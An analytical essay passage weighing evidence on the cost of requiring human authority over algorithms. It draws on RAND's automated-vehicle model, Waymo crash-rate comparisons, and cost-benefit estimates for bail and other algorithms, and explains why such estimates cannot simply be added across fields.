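The closest thing to a published total is for driving. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates road deaths with and without automated vehicles. The user sets how fast travel grows, how quickly people adopt the vehicles, how safe the vehicles are at first and how fast they improve. The user also chooses whether ordinary cars become safer, whether automation makes people travel more, and whether older automated vehicles can be upgraded.

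A simplified version of the calculation for one year is:

Lives saved = deaths without automated vehicles × their share of miles × reduction in deaths per mile

About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If automated vehicles covered 5% of miles and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save 185 lives a year. If they covered 80% of miles and were 90% safer, they would save about 26,600. Most of the benefit therefore comes from later years, when the cars are assumed to be both common and very safe.

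RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year they become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Year they cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
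| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in most of them it also saved more in the near term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives the report's shorter-term figures of thousands of deaths prevented over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

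Agreement among 500 scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they share the assumption that the cars are already safer than people when they go on sale. The model calculates the consequences of the user's assumptions. Kalra and Groves say that it does not predict how quickly people will adopt automated vehicles or how fast the vehicles will improve.

The most important assumption is that driverless cars improve faster when they drive more miles. If developers could learn as much from simulations and supervised tests, a strict safety standard would delay the cars less and cause fewer deaths. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the best policy probably lay between the two extremes.

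RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded a company that develops autonomous vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

The 520,000 figure also describes a different policy from a human-authority mandate. The model's strict policy delays driverless cars until they meet a safety standard, then allows them. A permanent ban would give up all 1.1 million lives saved in the early scenario. A rule that let the car drive but required a person on board to supervise could give up far fewer, but the comparison above does not include such a rule.

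### What the crash records show

Driverless cars have spread much more slowly than in the early scenario. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove only about 74,000 miles there that year without a human driver. By 2024, its driverless cars were covering almost 40 million miles a year across Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

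Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. In those years, companies had to report even tiny collisions involving automated cars to the federal government, whereas human drivers often don't tell the police about more serious ones. The researchers therefore read several companies' reports on 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have, or might have, called the police in 22% of them.

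| Per million miles | Waymo, no human driver | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported or reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The confidence interval for the 68% difference is 60% to 75%. Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix, where human drivers crash more often than in San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove adjusts for this and still gives a difference of about 67%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

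Teoh and colleagues cite an earlier study, published by Kusano and colleagues in 2024, that also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, by 55%. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 conference paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, calls such evaluations uniquely challenging. Kusano and his co-authors on that paper all work for Waymo. The insurance institute's study is more independent, although it too relies on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

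A crash can be recorded whether a person or a computer was driving, so crash data don't have the selective labels problem that bail records have. Researchers can therefore compare crash rates directly.

The comparison still has to be between similar trips. Waymo's cars did not use motorways during the study, so the researchers excluded motorways from the human data. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody published mileage by speed limit, so the study could not adjust for this. Waymo's cars were also empty in almost half of their crashes, which left fewer people to injure and helps explain the 81%.

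Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. Waymo had no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would have about a one in three chance of no fatal crash over that distance. That chance would fall to 5% at about 136 million miles.

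Deaths may fall by more or less than the 68% drop in crashes, because fatal crashes often involve higher speeds and the software may be better or worse at avoiding deadly collisions than minor ones. The crash data therefore support RAND's assumption that some driverless cars can be safer than people, but they cannot confirm its estimates of lives saved.

They also don't apply to every driverless car, because Waymo was the only company that published enough mileage for the comparison. Cruise, a competitor, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Uber's programme had ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Both cases support Kalra's warning about a backlash.

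Waymo cars operated without a human driver in Arizona, California and Texas during the study. A rule requiring a human driver has a welfare cost only if it stops cars that would otherwise be on the road. Suppose such a rule in another city meant that people drove 50 million miles a year that driverless cars would otherwise have driven. If the difference in the table held there, the rule would lead to about 139 more reportable crashes and 60 more injury crashes a year. These figures would not apply if the rule allowed the software to drive with a human attendant, because the study compares human drivers with cars that have nobody at the wheel.

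### The cost-benefit case for algorithms

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimate the social return on algorithms in bail, workplace inspections, heart tests and college courses. They use the marginal value of public funds, which is the benefit to the people affected divided by the net cost to the government. If a programme costs $10 million, saves the government $6 million and brings people $8 million in benefits, the ratio is 8 / (10 − 6) = 2. If a programme saves the government more than it costs, the ratio is counted as infinite.

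All four algorithms have an infinite value by this measure. The bail calculation is for New York City and uses the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the algorithm cut detentions by about 40%.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Bail decisions per year | 20,000 |
| Detentions at a 50% release rate | 10,000 |
| Detentions avoided if the algorithm decided every case | 4,000 |
| Detentions avoided if judges achieve a quarter of that | 1,000 |
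| Jail costs saved per detention avoided | $34,500 |
| Benefit to each person released | $3,200 |
| Cost of building and running the algorithm | $4 million |

The city would save $34.5 million in jail costs for a $4 million investment. The people released would gain freedom and earnings worth another $3.2 million.

The assumption that judges achieve a quarter of the gain is a guess, but it has some support. Ludwig and colleagues cite Albright's finding that algorithmic recommendations raised release rates in Kentucky by 15 percentage points, while their assumption requires an increase of only 5. They also note that New York's new tool, which Ludwig's research centre helped the city develop, recommends release for about 84% of defendants, compared with 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants under the old one. But judges may not follow these recommendations, and the formal evaluation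 of the tool was still in progress when they wrote.

The jail savings are another weak point. The researchers start with an average cost of $1,500 a day, assume that the city saves a fifth of it when one person leaves, and multiply the resulting $300 by an average stay of 115 days. Yang estimated the same daily saving at $20. At that figure, the city would save $2.3 million rather than $34.5 million. That is less than the algorithm would cost if it had to be rebuilt every year, so the value would be about 1.9 instead of infinity. But the city had used the same algorithm from 2019 until at least early 2024. Spread over five years, its cost would be $0.8 million a year, and the value would be infinite again.

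So giving judges a good algorithm may be worthwhile even under quite pessimistic assumptions. Judges still make every decision in this calculation, so the gain is available under any mandate that allows advice, and the calculation does not estimate what a human-authority mandate costs.

At most, the mandate could block the other three quarters of the simulated gain, or 3,000 avoided detentions a year. Ludwig and colleagues value each avoided detention at $37,700, for a total of $113 million. With Yang's jail cost, the total is $16.5 million. Both totals assume that New York would let the algorithm decide every case if the law allowed it, and that the simulated 40% would hold in practice.

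The other three examples fit the question less well:

- **Heart tests.** The algorithm would save Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, about $4.8 billion a year. But this assumes full compliance and also applies a stricter standard for when a test is worth its cost. Doctors could adopt a stricter standard without an algorithm, so only part of the saving comes from better predictions.
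- **Workplace inspections.** Better targeting would prevent at least 15,934 serious injuries, worth $844 million to workers. The comparison is with a rule that selects workplaces by their past injuries, not with an inspector's judgment.
- **College courses.** A randomised trial in seven colleges found that an algorithm put more students directly into college-level classes without lowering pass rates. It saved the government $230 per student and cost $140. The alternative was a placement test, so this trial did not compare an algorithm with human decisions either.

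Ludwig and colleagues want their results to encourage more research and careful trials. They are not arguing that governments should necessarily expand these programmes, and they say it would be premature to claim that algorithms have higher returns than other policies on average.

### Why results from different fields don't add up

RAND's estimate covers only driving, and Ludwig and colleagues report four separate returns without adding them. Neither gives a total cost of mandating human authority across fields, and adding up the published results would not produce one.

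The decisions studied are not a random sample of those that mandates cover. Researchers choose bail because it has many cases, detailed records and one outcome to predict. A dismissal for misconduct or a parole decision may have none of these features, and the algorithm's advantage could be much smaller there. Ludwig and colleagues also restrict their examples to algorithms that are carefully built and suited to the policymaker's goals, so their returns are weak evidence about the average algorithm an agency might buy.

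The studies also compare algorithms with different baselines. New York's judges had a simple checklist, the mid-Atlantic judges saw an algorithm's recommendation, and Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Replacing an unaided person brings a larger gain than replacing someone who already has a good tool. In a study of police misconduct that Ludwig and colleagues cite, an algorithm was only modestly better than counting each officer's past incidents.

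The algorithms also come from different periods. A total might add the cost of excluding a bail model trained on arrests from 2008–2013 to the cost of excluding a driverless car from 2024, which is a very different technology. A newer bail model might do better, although the mid-Atlantic city's simple scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated model of the type used in New York. Better software may therefore raise the total a lot in one field and hardly at all in another.

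Adding up the published estimates would count some benefits twice. The $844 million from better inspections is income that workers would otherwise lose, and Ludwig and colleagues calculate that the government would collect $209 million of it in taxes. Their formula uses both figures because it separates people's benefits from the government's budget, but a total for society should include only the $844 million, which already contains the $209 million. For bail, the published reductions in detention and in misconduct are alternatives, so they can't be added together either.

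Results can also change with scale. Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms avoid a common problem with social programmes, which often get worse as they expand because skilled staff are scarce. Software can make the millionth prediction as well as the first, but the jail beds, inspectors and hospital equipment it helps to allocate remain limited. If hospitals do a third fewer heart tests, Medicare's spending on them falls at once, but the hospitals still have the staff and machines. Society therefore saves less than Medicare does, at least at first. Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could reduce or even reverse their safety benefit by adding traffic.

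A small town may have too few cases to justify the cost of its own algorithm. If it built a bail algorithm for $4 million, it would have to avoid at least 116 detentions to recover the cost in one year, even if each one avoided saved $34,500. Sharing an algorithm would cost each town much less, but that saving would hold only if the algorithm predicted equally well in all of them.

Including more fields would not make these errors cancel out if they are all in the same direction. Suppose an analyst adds up the costs for ten fields, assuming that every decision would switch to an algorithm without the mandate. If only a quarter would switch in each field, the total is four times too high, just as it would be with one field.
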